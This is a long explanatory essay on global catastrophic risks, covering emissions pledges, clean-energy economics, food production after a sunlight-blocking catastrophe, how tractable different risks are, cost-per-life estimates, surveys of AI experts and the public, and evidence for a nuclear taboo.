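UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) concludes that the new pledges "barely moved the needle". It attributes 0.1°C of the improvement in 2025 to changes in method and expects the United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement to cancel another 0.1°C.

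The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, as Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* had said it would. Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century* reports that the 2026 outlook worsened because of this withdrawal and because estimates of past emissions were revised upward. UNEP also stopped counting the American pledge, which makes the gap between countries' pledges and their actions look smaller, although governments have made little progress in closing it.

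About two-thirds of countries have submitted new pledges. If these were fully carried out, emissions would be 11% to 15% lower in 2035 than in 2025. UNEP's most ambitious path requires a 45% cut, and warming would still reach 1.7°C or 1.8°C before returning to 1.5°C. Bringing it back down would mean removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, or about eight years of emissions, and nobody knows whether that is possible.

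### Did prices or policies do the work?

The effect of cheap clean energy is hard to separate from the effect of policy, because policy helped make clean energy cheap. Suppose solar power starts out four times as expensive as coal power, and its price falls by 20% each time the total number of panels ever produced doubles. After six doublings, solar power still costs about 5% more than coal power. After seven, it costs about 16% less, but by then the total number of panels produced is 128 times what it was at the start. Until solar power became cheaper, buyers who cared only about price would have chosen coal power.

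Somebody therefore had to want solar power for another reason. Germany, for instance, began guaranteeing high prices for it in 2000. Sandberg thinks people may have originally developed low-emission energy because they feared running out of fossil fuels, with pollution and climate change becoming powerful reasons later. UNEP finds evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions, and *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (Balkan Green Energy News, 2025) reports that UNEP credits the Paris Agreement with encouraging renewable energy.

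So the falling prices depended on good motives. A limited number of governments and buyers had to pay extra for a few decades before the price was low enough to also attract people who didn't care about the climate. This is still a large achievement, because it is much easier to find a few generous early buyers than to make everyone permanently generous.

Cheap clean power also doesn't by itself lead companies to close old power stations. Suppose electricity costs $40 a unit from a new solar farm and $70 from a new coal plant, but an existing coal plant can keep running for $30. A company that wants to make money will build the solar farm and go on burning coal. It will close the old plant only if solar power falls below $30, or a tax or regulation makes coal more expensive.

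US emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's, because people used more electricity and coal power recovered. Cheap solar panels did not prevent this, and President Trump has rolled back clean energy policies and promoted fossil fuels, according to Daily Sabah. In Eos' *UN Emissions Gap Report*, Rachel Cleetus of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, partly blames obstruction by fossil fuel interests for the world's slow progress. Companies that stand to lose from a substitute have a reason to fight it, and they have more to lose as the substitute improves.

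### Food without sunlight

A nuclear war, an enormous volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact could each ruin harvests by filling the upper atmosphere with soot, sulphur or dust. The same food plans could therefore help against all three, whether or not anyone can prevent them.

*No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 152 documents on what would help different regions survive global catastrophes. Some propose ways to produce food with little sunlight. Seaweed could supply a significant share of the world's calories, especially around the Pacific. Factories could make protein by feeding methane to microbes, and people could grow fungi on wood. Farmers could plant cold-tolerant crops in places that are now too warm for them. Paper mills and breweries could switch to making food.

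Factories have changed products quickly before, as when American car makers turned to fighter planes in the Second World War, but people can't go long without food. Jehn and colleagues find that converting quickly to new foods would depend on having engineering designs ready and knowing how to build the plants fast. Much of the evidence comes from models, since no modern society has had to feed itself this way. A nuclear winter could also freeze pipes and damage most drinking water systems north of about 25° latitude, an area that includes all of Europe and nearly all of the United States.

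Trade would also matter a great deal. After the eruption of Tambora in Indonesia in 1815, famine in Europe would have been worse without imports from Russia. If governments banned food exports after a modern catastrophe, each would be protecting its own people while making others hungrier. Growing seaweed for food would not entirely solve this collective action problem.

Reducing one risk can make another harder to survive. Solar panels and wind turbines would produce less power after a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption, so a country that had replaced its coal plants with them might have less electricity than if it had kept the plants. Relying on fossil fuels would also be risky, because many countries import them and trade might stop. Geothermal and hydroelectric power would be more useful for the countries that have them.

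### Where people might survive

Jehn and colleagues conclude that no place is resilient against every kind of global catastrophe. Australia does best across the literature. It is far from most likely nuclear targets, grows a lot of food, and has several climate zones and very little volcanic activity. But it depends on trade, and its alliance with the United States might make it a target. New Zealand is also isolated and produces plenty of food, but it has active volcanoes and little industry.

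Australia's position is a rough estimate. Jehn and colleagues counted how often the documents named a country, added their own inferences about which countries had the right features, and call the results illustrative. The desirable features also conflict. A remote island is easier to protect from a pandemic, but it may not be able to make its own medicines or spare parts. Advanced industry helps a country adapt, but also makes it more vulnerable if its power grid fails.

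The Covid-19 pandemic provides some evidence. Island countries had about 65 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 194 elsewhere. In 2020 and 2021, places that tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it had about two fewer deaths per 100,000 than normal, while places that did not had 167 more. The policy may not explain the whole difference, since islands can close their borders more easily. Trust in government and low inequality were also associated with better results, so physical isolation was only part of the explanation.

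Some researchers would go further and build underground refuges that are isolated, self-sufficient and always staffed. These would be most useful against a pandemic, because a virus can't infect people who have no contact with it. They would be less reliable against an enemy who was hunting survivors and could plan for the refuges. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention the objection that refuges would add little, since submarine crews, isolated peoples and existing shelters already provide some of the same protection.

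### When protection goes wrong

It can be hard to tell whether a technology will protect people or endanger them. In the 1960s, Soviet military censors allowed Pyotr Ufimtsev to publish his work on how surfaces reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers later used it to help design a stealth bomber.

Even a purely defensive tool may defend the wrong people. The essay *Beyond Defensive Technology* gives the example of making AI systems harder to trick into breaking their rules. This helps stop criminals from misusing them, but it could also help a dictator who uses AI to monitor the population, because dissidents could no longer trick it into ignoring them. Dual use is a much smaller problem for solar panels and stored grain, so it is a reason to choose protective technologies carefully rather than give up on them.

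People also have to pay for protection and use it properly. The locks on American nuclear weapons worked, but Sandberg recounts that the armed forces resented them and took many years to install them fully. Officers may have set the codes to a row of zeros. Defensive acceleration faces a similar problem on a larger scale. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* objects that the approach relies on engineers choosing to build only protective things, and on a culture that will still reward them for this long after its founders are dead, although incentives may pull that culture in another direction.

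Countries have less reason to wait for others to act when funding resilience than when funding prevention, because more of the benefit stays at home. Stored grain feeds a country's own people first, while an asteroid survey benefits the whole world. But politicians may still put off the spending until after the next election.

Finally, people who feel safer may take more risks. *Beyond Defensive Technology* suggests that a government with better bunkers might be more willing to start a war, or that its enemies might attack before the bunkers were finished. If bunkers halved the deaths in a war but made war three times as likely, expected deaths would rise by half. The essay gives no evidence that any government has reasoned this way, and the size of the effect is unknown. The worry also applies only to dangers caused by human choices, so a food reserve might conceivably make a leader less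 afraid of nuclear war but wouldn't affect the chance of a volcanic eruption.

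## The view that risks cannot be sharply ranked by tractability

Anyone deciding whether to fund food reserves, treaties or telescopes would like to know which risk an extra dollar would reduce most. Researchers usually estimate this by multiplying a problem's importance (the good that comes from solving 1% of it), tractability and neglectedness.

benefit per extra dollar = (benefit ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollars)

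The percentages cancel, leaving benefit divided by dollars. In the earlier example, doubling the $50 million spent on a 1 in 1,000 risk removed a tenth of the risk. If the catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, the extra $50 million saves 800,000 lives on average, or one for every $62.50. For an equally large and tractable risk on which the world already spends $5 billion, saving each life costs $6,250.

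The claim that risks rooted in motives are the hardest to reduce ranks risks by tractability. Some researchers think that tractability varies too little between risks, or that people know too little about it, for a firm ranking.

### Logarithmic returns

Nobody knows how much work most of these problems would take to solve. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who helped devise the three layers of defence, argues that this uncertainty alone lets us roughly estimate what extra work will achieve.

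If a problem will be solved once people have spent enough on it, "enough" could be anything from $10 million to $10 billion. Without further evidence, it is reasonable to treat each tenfold range as equally likely, as Bostrom did with the number of destructive people. There are about ten doublings between $10 million and $10 billion, so each has about a 10% chance of solving the problem. Going from $10 million to $20 million is then worth as much, on average, as going from $5 billion to $10 billion. Returns are called logarithmic when each doubling of resources yields about the same amount of further progress.

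Cotton-Barratt finds the same pattern in fields that contain many separate problems. Suppose a field has ten problems that cost $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million and ten that cost $100 million, all equally valuable. If researchers start with the easiest, the first ten cost $10 million in total, the next ten $100 million and the last ten $1 billion. Each batch does as much good as the one before but costs ten times as much. Even if researchers can't tell which problems are easy and work on all of them at once, returns in his models diminish only slightly more slowly. The argument holds only if difficulties vary by several factors of ten, harder problems aren't systematically more valuable, and no single discovery outweighs all the others.

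Some evidence supports the pattern. Cotton-Barratt points out that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has risen roughly linearly while the resources spent on finding them have grown exponentially. Manufacturing costs also tend to fall by a fixed percentage each time production doubles, as the price of solar panels has. He expects the pattern to break down at the beginning of a field, where returns may be higher, and at the end, where they may be lower. Research on preventing supereruptions has hardly begun and the search for large asteroids is nearly over, so the pattern may not hold for either.

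### A hundredfold range

Thomas Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, uses logarithmic returns to criticise a common argument. One person says that problem A is 300 times larger than problem B, and another replies that B still deserves a good share of the money because A might be 100 times less tractable. Kwa thinks the second person is making a much stronger claim than they realise.

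Kwa's baseline is a problem where doubling the resources would solve 10% of it. If a problem is ten times less tractable, each doubling solves only 1%, so solving 10% takes ten doublings, or 1,024 (2¹⁰) times the resources. Kwa thinks that with a thousand times the resources, humanity would have a much better than 10% chance of doing almost anything that is possible in theory, such as starting a Mars colony or proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproved when he wrote.

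At the other extreme, one doubling would completely solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline. Kwa thinks such problems are rarely also large and neglected. If a problem is one that people seriously consider, each doubling should therefore usually solve between 1% and 100% of it, a hundredfold range. By comparison, the careers adviser 80,000 Hours uses scales that cover a factor of 100 million for importance and a million for neglectedness.

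A 100-fold difference in tractability is still large. If doubling the resources spent on each of two equally large and equally neglected risks removes 30% of one and 1% of the other, the first is a far better use of money. Kwa's argument only limits how large a difference in other factors tractability can outweigh. A risk that is 10,000 times larger than another and equally neglected remains the better target even if it is 100 times less tractable.

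Tractability also depends on how broadly people define a problem. One reader of Kwa's post noted that people tend to define problems so that they are mostly unsolved. Hardly anyone describes world hunger as 90% solved, although fewer than 10% of people are undernourished. Suppose that false alarms cause a tenth of the risk of nuclear war, and that a $10 million project would halve the risk from false alarms. The project would solve 50% of the problem of false alarms but only 5% of the problem of nuclear war. It would save the same number of lives per dollar under either definition, because the narrower problem is proportionally less important. But a ranking of "nuclear war" and "asteroids" by tractability alone partly reflects how broad those labels are.

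### Are motives an exception?

Kwa accepts that some problems fall far outside the range. A problem may be unsolvable in theory, as teleportation may be. Or there may be no plan of attack, which is why, according to the mathematician Richard Hamming, Bell Labs never worked on time travel or antigravity, even though success would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize. The returns may also not be logarithmic. When someone clears a heap of rubbish from a backyard, for example, the last truckload takes about as much work to haul away as the first.

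A hotline or a better warning system can lower the risk of nuclear war even if human rivalry never ends, so the exception for unsolvable problems doesn't apply to nuclear war.

There is no shortage of plans either. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), the report for the US government that covers all six risks, includes a table of ways to reduce each one. For nuclear war, the report lists easing international tensions, cutting the number and power of weapons, missile defence, bomb shelters, and stores of food and medicine. For climate change, it describes an extensive range of technological, regulatory and behavioural options. But Willis and colleagues know of no credible way to prevent a supereruption, so the exception for problems without a plan of attack best fits a purely technical risk. Someone who thinks motives are the main obstacle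 could fairly object that "reduce international tensions" is an aim rather than a plan.

The best argument for treating motives as an exception is that opponents respond to what campaigners do, while magma doesn't. Suppose campaigners for a carbon tax spend $10 million, the coal industry spends $90 million, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total. The campaigners have a 10% chance. If they double their spending, it rises to 18%, but if the industry then doubles its spending too, it falls back to 10%. But an industry won't always match its opponents' spending, because at some point lobbying costs more than the tax would.

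Motives can also make returns better than logarithmic. In the earlier example, a hundred laboratories each had an independent 1% chance of publishing the recipe for a dangerous pathogen, so the chance that at least one would publish it was 63%. If inspectors completely secured 50 of them, that chance would fall to 39%, and if they secured 90, to about 10%. Securing the ninetieth laboratory would reduce the risk by more than securing the first. Returns can grow in a similar way for a treaty with trade restrictions, since its last members are easier to recruit than its first.

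A more general objection to relying on logarithmic returns is that people often know something about a problem. In a comment on Kwa's post, Cotton-Barratt calls logarithmic returns an assumption for people who don't know a problem's structure. When Covid-19 appeared, nobody had yet spent anything on a vaccine for it. But it was obvious that increasing spending from $1 million to $2 million would achieve very little, because billions of people would need doses, whereas increasing it from $100 billion to $200 billion might make a real difference.

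People have also tried to prevent war for centuries, and their failures are evidence that it is hard to prevent. Other readers of Kwa's post disagreed about how strong such evidence is. They imagined a high school student who has spent 100 hours on a maths problem without solving it, and asked how likely the student would be to solve it in another 100. One reader thought the chance was probably above 1%, because the student might find a trick. Another thought it could reasonably be lower if the student had tried every method they knew and couldn't learn new ones. Governments can learn new methods. For instance, satellites made it much easier for them to check whether a rival was keeping an arms treaty.

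### Baum's objections to ranking

When asked to rank AI, nuclear weapons, asteroids, extreme climate change and biological threats by tractability, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute said he didn't think it made sense to do so. He thinks there are tractable opportunities across a variety of risks.

One of his reasons is that tractability depends on who is acting. Someone trained in both international security and catastrophic risk has good opportunities to influence nuclear weapons policy, while most other people have few. This matters a great deal to a person choosing a career but less to a government, which can hire whoever it needs.

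Another reason is that the risks affect one another. Nuclear power reduces carbon emissions, but it can also make it easier for a country to build nuclear weapons, which is why governments have argued for years about Iran's nuclear programme. Nuclear explosives might deflect an asteroid, but planning to use them could give states another reason to keep them. Better relations between countries would reduce several risks at once. If a programme removed 2% of the risk from climate change and added 1% to the risk of nuclear war, we would need to know the size of both risks to tell whether it had made the world safer. A tractability score for climate change alone would leave out the added risk of nuclear war.

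Baum also thinks that when a risk gets a lot of attention, people take most of the easy opportunities. The formula already allows for some of this. If returns are logarithmic, each doubling of spending solves as much as the last, so a dollar achieves less in a crowded field because it is a smaller percentage increase. Baum's point is a problem for the formula only if returns fall faster than that, as they may when a field's work is nearly finished.

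The search for asteroids illustrates how much more expensive the last part of a job can be. Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, estimates that the search has cost $600 million so far. He assumes that, before the search, there was a 1 in 5,000 chance per century of an impact by an asteroid one to ten kilometres wide, that it would kill 1.9 billion people, and that finding the asteroid early would give a 5% chance of preventing those deaths. On these assumptions, the search cost about $31,600 per life saved.

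Newberry estimates that finding the remaining asteroids would cost about $75,000 per life saved, assuming a total cost of $1.2 billion and a remaining risk of 1 in 120,000. But here he leaves out the 5% chance of success and treats finding an asteroid as enough to save everyone. Including that chance raises the cost to about $1.5 million per life, 48 times that of the earlier search. The 5% is only a placeholder, and DART's success a year later is a reason to think it is too low for an asteroid found decades ahead. A higher chance of success would lower the cost per life of both searches without changing the ratio.

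Opportunities also vary within a single risk. Baum points out that the largest asteroids do the most damage but are also the easiest to find, so the most extreme part of the risk may be the most tractable. He says that reducing the risk of nuclear war is in one sense easy, because leaders only have to refrain from launching the weapons, but in another sense very difficult, because the risk comes from hostility between major countries. This partly supports the argument from motives, but he sees many useful changes to nuclear policy that don't require ending the hostility.

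### Do cost estimates sort by motive?

If motives made risks much harder to reduce, we might expect it to cost more to save a life from an engineered pandemic than from an asteroid. Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, estimated that preventing extinction-level asteroid impacts would cost about $2.50 per life-year saved. He counted future generations, assuming that without extinction 10 billion people would be alive at any time for the next 1.6 million years. According to AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation*, he also assumed that the programme would be 50% effective. On these assumptions, for example, spending $20 billion to halve a one-in-a-million risk would cost $2.50 per life-year.

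Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, made a similar calculation for biological weapons. They considered spending $250 billion over a century to bring health systems everywhere up to international standards. The World Bank had suggested that this would prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that it would remove only 1% of the extinction risk, since anyone who built a pathogen capable of causing extinction would probably design it to defeat medical countermeasures. They divide the cost by the expected number of catastrophes in a century, the life-years lost in each (about 10¹⁶) and the share of the risk removed. With a 2% chance of extinction, the result is

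$250 billion ÷ (0.02 × 10¹⁶ × 0.01) = $0.125 per life-year

The 2% comes from an informal survey at a 2008 conference. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also estimated the risk from studies of laboratory research on dangerous viruses, and from the pattern of deaths in past wars and terrorist attacks. Their lowest risk estimate gives a cost of about $1,600 per life-year, nearly 13,000 times the lowest cost. The costs differ only because the estimates of how likely extinction is differ, since the assumed 1% reduction is the same in every case.

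Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the methods the US government uses to evaluate road safety. They propose a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They estimate a chance of about 1.85% that one of these kills at least 5 billion people in that decade, and assume that the package would lower it by at least 0.1 percentage points. This would save 181,500 American lives on average. Valuing each life at $7 million and discounting future benefits by 7% a year, they estimate the benefit at $646 billion. With assumptions they consider more reasonable, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

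| Estimate | Risk | Assumed effect | Lives counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matheny | Asteroids | Removes 50% of the risk | Present and future people | $2.50 per life-year |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie | Biological weapons | Removes 1% of the risk | Present and future people | $0.125 to $1,600 per life-year |
| Newberry, search so far | Asteroids | 5% chance of preventing the deaths | People alive at the impact | $31,600 per life |
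| Shulman and Thornley | Nuclear war, pandemics, AI | Removes 0.1 percentage points of a 1.85% risk | Americans | Benefits at least 1.6 times costs |

These costs do not separate the risks that involve human motives from those that don't. The two estimates that count future generations put the cost for asteroids in the middle of the range for biological weapons. If we count everyone alive, rather than only Americans, we can also compare Shulman and Thornley's package with Newberry's asteroid search. Lowering the chance of 5 billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million lives on average, at $80,000 each. That is more than the asteroid search has cost per life so far, but far less than the $1.5 million per life for finding the remaining asteroids.

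But reducing a risk can cost little per life saved because the risk is large or neglected, even if it is not very tractable. Nobody measured tractability in any of these cases. Shulman and Thornley defend their estimate of a 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. They also don't divide the benefit among the three risks, although nearly $300 billion of the cost is for pandemics and at most $10 billion each is for nuclear war and AI.

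The assumed effects differ in the direction that the argument from motives predicts, with 50% for asteroids and 1% for pathogens designed to kill. But Millett and Snyder-Beattie chose the low figure because an attacker would adapt, which is one of the steps in that argument, so their calculation can't be evidence for that step.

We can convert the 1% into a rough figure for tractability. The US government planned to spend almost $13 billion on health security in 2017, and $250 billion over a century is $2.5 billion a year. That would increase spending by about 19%, or a quarter of a doubling. Removing 1% of the risk with a quarter of a doubling works out to about 4% per doubling, which is less than half of Kwa's baseline but well within his range. The figure would be higher if we included other countries' spending, because $2.5 billion would then be a smaller proportional increase.

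Other inputs can matter more than tractability. UVA Darden's *Evaluating investments in asteroid detection* describes an analysis that depended most on the value placed on each human life, for which published figures run from $45,000 to $18.3 million. Estimates of the risks also vary. Willis and colleagues report that published estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century range from negligible to over 80%. The Australian Treasury lecture cites calculations by the economist Charles Jones that would justify spending 1% of GDP a year on reducing existential risk from AI, or over 8% in his main case, without giving any weight to future generations. But his calculations cover only AI, so they can't be used to rank it against the other risks.

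### A survey of AI experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 risks, all from AI, using the same questions for each. It surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The experts considered the risks over five years, first assuming that governments and organisations would carry on as usual, and then assuming that they would make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

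On a five-point scale, these efforts lowered the average severity of every risk by 0.36 to 0.53 points. The similar reductions are only limited evidence that tractability doesn't vary much, because the scale's top category covered everything from a million deaths, or $100 billion in losses, up to extinction, and so could hide large differences between the worst outcomes.

The experts also estimated the chance that each risk would reach that top category. If anything, the assumed efforts lowered this chance most for the risk that depends most on coordination. That risk is competition between developers, which is almost entirely a matter of incentives, and its estimate fell from about 17% to 7%. The estimate for misalignment, which is much more technical, fell from about 17% to 9%, and the estimate for the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks, which often involves hostile intent, fell from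 21% to 12%.

Saeri and colleagues warn that they can't tell how much of a large fall in risk reflects tractability, since a risk that starts higher has further to fall. Starting levels don't explain why competition and misalignment fell by different amounts, because both started at about the same level. But the two falls differ by only about two percentage points, and different experts may have imagined different policies.

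A more serious problem is that the second scenario assumes governments and organisations have already agreed to act. Researchers would still have to find methods that work against misalignment. But most of the difficulty with competition between developers is getting them and their governments to hold back, and the experts were told to assume that much of this difficulty had been overcome.

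## Can the motives themselves be changed?

Most people already think human extinction would be bad and that governments could make it less likely, but they don't make preventing it their top priority. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies, four in the United States and one in China, that asked people about extinction and tested whether their priorities would change.

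About two-thirds of people in the three opinion surveys said that extinction within the next century would be bad. In the first American survey, 92% thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly, and 63% agreed that doing so should be the very highest priority of governments and society. But when 251 other Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. People in the first survey could agree that extinction was the highest priority without weighing it against other specific issues, as the ranking required.

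The researchers also asked how likely extinction is, and how likely it would have to be before preventing it should come first.

| | United States (185 people) | China (143 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of the chance of extinction | 5% | 15% |
| Median chance at which prevention should come first | 30% | 40% |
| Share who thought extinction too unlikely to come first | 71% | 64% |

The differences between the countries are small enough to be chance. People don't seem to dismiss the danger either, since 80 specialists in extinction risk gave a similar median estimate, 6%, in another survey. A 5% chance of losing 8 billion people means 400 million deaths on average, yet most people surveyed in these countries would want the chance to be several times higher before they put preventing extinction first.

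### Two attempts to change priorities

Coleman and colleagues tried to change this with two experiments. In one, they asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. Half were first asked the same question about a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of one million, to help them see how much more is at stake in extinction. This seems to have worked. The median answer for extinction was 9.5% among those who considered the city first and 20% among those who didn't.

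Everyone then weighed reducing extinction risks against five current problems, on a scale from −3 (strongly favour the current problem) to +3 (strongly favour reducing extinction risks). The averages were 0.64 for those who had considered the city and 0.54 for those who had not, which is no clear difference. Those who had considered the city had lowered their threshold for making extinction prevention the top priority, but they did not clearly give it more priority.

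The other experiment, with 568 Americans, tested a 10-to-15-minute lesson on expected value, the chance of an event multiplied by the size of its consequences. Most people learned the method, with 85% solving at least two of three practice problems. But their average priority score was almost the same as that of people who had no lesson (−0.69 and −0.68). The lesson also lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%, which gave them less reason to make preventing it their first priority.

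Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, but that may be too strong. The control groups in the two experiments answered similar questions two months apart and averaged 0.54 and −0.68. This gap is far larger than any effect of the interventions, so something about the samples or the surveys probably affected the answers even though the arguments didn't.

The stable priorities may also reflect values rather than mistakes. Someone can understand expected value and still think we owe more to people suffering now than to people who may never be born. Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine such moral preferences rigorously. They add that some people may think the risk could be reduced in principle but doubt that anyone knows how, while others may think extinction is inevitable. The questions were about extinction in general, and people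 might respond differently to a specific danger such as an engineered virus.

Governments could do much more to prevent extinction even if it isn't the top priority. The median person in the first American survey thought the world spends 2% of its income on reducing extinction risks and should spend 11%, which would be more than $10 trillion a year. The entire search for asteroids has cost about $600 million. People might not accept the taxes needed to match their answers, but public indifference doesn't obviously explain why spending is so low.

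### How the question changes the answer

Judgements of how bad extinction would be are easier to shift. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, asking people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity and a catastrophe that kills everyone. Most people ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, but they disagreed about whether the step from the first to the second or from the second to the third was worse.

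Someone who thinks mainly about the victims will say that going from no deaths to 80% is worse than going from 80% to 100%, because it kills four times as many people. Someone who thinks mainly about the future will say that the step from 80% to 100% is worse, because the survivors of the smaller catastrophe could rebuild. The table shows the share who gave this second answer, among those who had ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

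| What people read | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three outcomes only | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| The same outcomes for zebras | 44% | 35% | Not tested |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | Not tested |
| A reminder to consider the long-term future | 50% | 39% | Not tested |
| A very long and happy future if humanity survives | 77% | 67% | 77% |

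When the question was about zebras, or about people becoming sterile instead of being killed, people had less reason to dwell on violent human deaths. More of them then noticed what extinction adds to the harm, though the American result for sterility could be chance. A short reminder about the future roughly doubled the share who noticed this in both countries. The description of a happy future had the largest effect, but it also told people something new about what extinction would destroy. Changing their answer was therefore reasonable and doesn't show that they had been biased before.

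Schubert and colleagues also put the question to people who had made reducing existential risk their main cause. Without any prompting, 24 of 28 thought the step to extinction was worse. This belief may have led them to take up the cause, or they may have picked it up from others who work on it. The experiments didn't test whether a new opinion lasts or leads anyone to donate or vote differently. Coleman's results are a reason for doubt, since participants changed a belief about extinction without changing where it ranked among their priorities.

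### Large numbers and unfamiliar dangers

Two well-known biases might explain why people neglect catastrophes. One is scope neglect, in which people barely respond to the size of a problem. Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008) describes a survey that asked people how much extra tax they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. On average, they would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. One explanation is that they picture a single exhausted bird soaked in oil and pay according to how the picture makes them feel.

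Scope neglect also affects decisions about human lives. When researchers increased the stated risk of death from drinking water 600-fold, people were willing to pay only four times as much to remove it.

The other bias is availability, which means judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. People who live on flood plains tend to prepare for floods like the ones they remember, not for larger ones. Yudkowsky infers that people may underestimate the risk of extinction because nobody has experienced it.

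Later evidence supports scope neglect better than it supports this inference. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) asked 2,957 Americans about an imaginary war with Iran in which a nuclear strike would save American soldiers. The share who preferred the strike to continuing the ground war was only four percentage points lower when it would kill 2 million Iranian civilians (27.6%) than when it would kill 100,000 (31.6%).

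But people did respond to the numbers when they saw both strikes together. Of those who had first chosen to kill 2 million, 259 switched to the smaller strike and 56 kept their choice. The flat result for the birds isn't typical either. In a 1997 review, the economist Richard Carson found that most surveys that tested for scope neglect detected some willingness to pay more for a larger benefit. Scope neglect therefore seems to be a real tendency that a good comparison can weaken.

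The inference about extinction is harder to defend, because Coleman's median estimates of 5% and 15% are not low. An earlier study found that only 3% of people expected extinction within a century, so people's answers may depend on whether researchers ask how likely extinction is or when it will happen. Lack of experience might make extinction feel less urgent without making it seem unlikely.

### Is there a nuclear taboo?

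Moral norms can change even if individual priorities resist argument. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that this happened with nuclear weapons. In a 1999 article and a later book, *The Nuclear Taboo*, she traces how public opposition grew after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and helped restrain American leaders in conflicts with North Korea, China and North Vietnam. By a taboo she means that people treat the act as unthinkable, as most people treat cannibalism, and don't weigh its advantages.

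If she is right, a powerful moral restraint developed around the most destructive weapon ever used in only a few decades. The share of Americans who supported the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki fell from 85% immediately after the war to 45% in 2015, according to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*.

Survey experiments suggest that the public has no such taboo. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) found that Americans were much more willing to use nuclear weapons when these were more likely than conventional weapons to destroy an important target. Those who objected seemed mainly to fear setting a precedent that would lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. People who hold a taboo wouldn't weigh consequences in this way.

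In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) then imagined a modern version of the choice President Truman faced in 1945. The United States is fighting a ground war in Iran that it expects to win, but only after 20,000 Americans die. A nuclear strike on an Iranian city would end the war sooner. About 60% of Americans approved of a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and almost as many approved of one that would kill 2 million (The Harvard Crimson, 2017).

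The later survey by Slovic and colleagues used the same scenario but varied the number of American soldiers at risk. When the story didn't mention military deaths, about 14% preferred a nuclear strike. With 100 soldiers at risk, more than 20% did. With 40,000 at risk, 50% preferred the strike that would kill 100,000 civilians and 36% the one that would kill 2 million. Overall, people chose to continue the ground war about 70% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 60% from 2017, because people may approve of a decision by their president that they wouldn't have made themselves.

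Among people who had first considered only the strike that would kill 2 million, support for some nuclear strike rose from 27.6% to 40% when they were also offered the one that would kill 100,000. Comparing the two strikes made people more sensitive to the number of deaths, but it also made killing 100,000 people seem more acceptable. An adviser who gives a president an extreme option next to a "moderate" one could have the same effect, perhaps unintentionally.

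Support for using nuclear weapons isn't limited to Americans. *The Nuclear Taboo Is a Myth* (Schwartz, 2024) reports that in surveys in China, Britain, France and Israel, a majority or close to it would back nuclear use by their own government if it saved soldiers or worked better. In Schwartz's own experiments in the United States and India, between 37% and 54% of participants supported nuclear strikes by other countries. But he accepts that there is a norm weaker than a taboo, since many people still objected after he had emphasised the benefits. None of the targets in his scenarios had nuclear weapons, and support might have been lower if they could have retaliated.

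Other experiments have found more restraint. *Atomic responsiveness* (Smetana, Sukin and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which few Americans, Japanese or South Koreans supported nuclear strikes on North Korea. Vivid descriptions of a nuclear explosion reduce support, as do reminders that the law forbids targeting civilians.

In a real crisis, though, people would also hear arguments for a strike. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* reports that when Sagan and Valentino presented arguments on both sides, most messages had little lasting effect. The exception was the warning about setting a precedent, which reduced support even after people heard counter-arguments. Legal and moral arguments had much smaller effects.

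Respondents in all these surveys imagine a decision they will never have to make. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that the scenarios are fictitious and lack real political stakes. Leaders also differ from the public, and earlier research found that officials were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons even when doing so offered a major military advantage.

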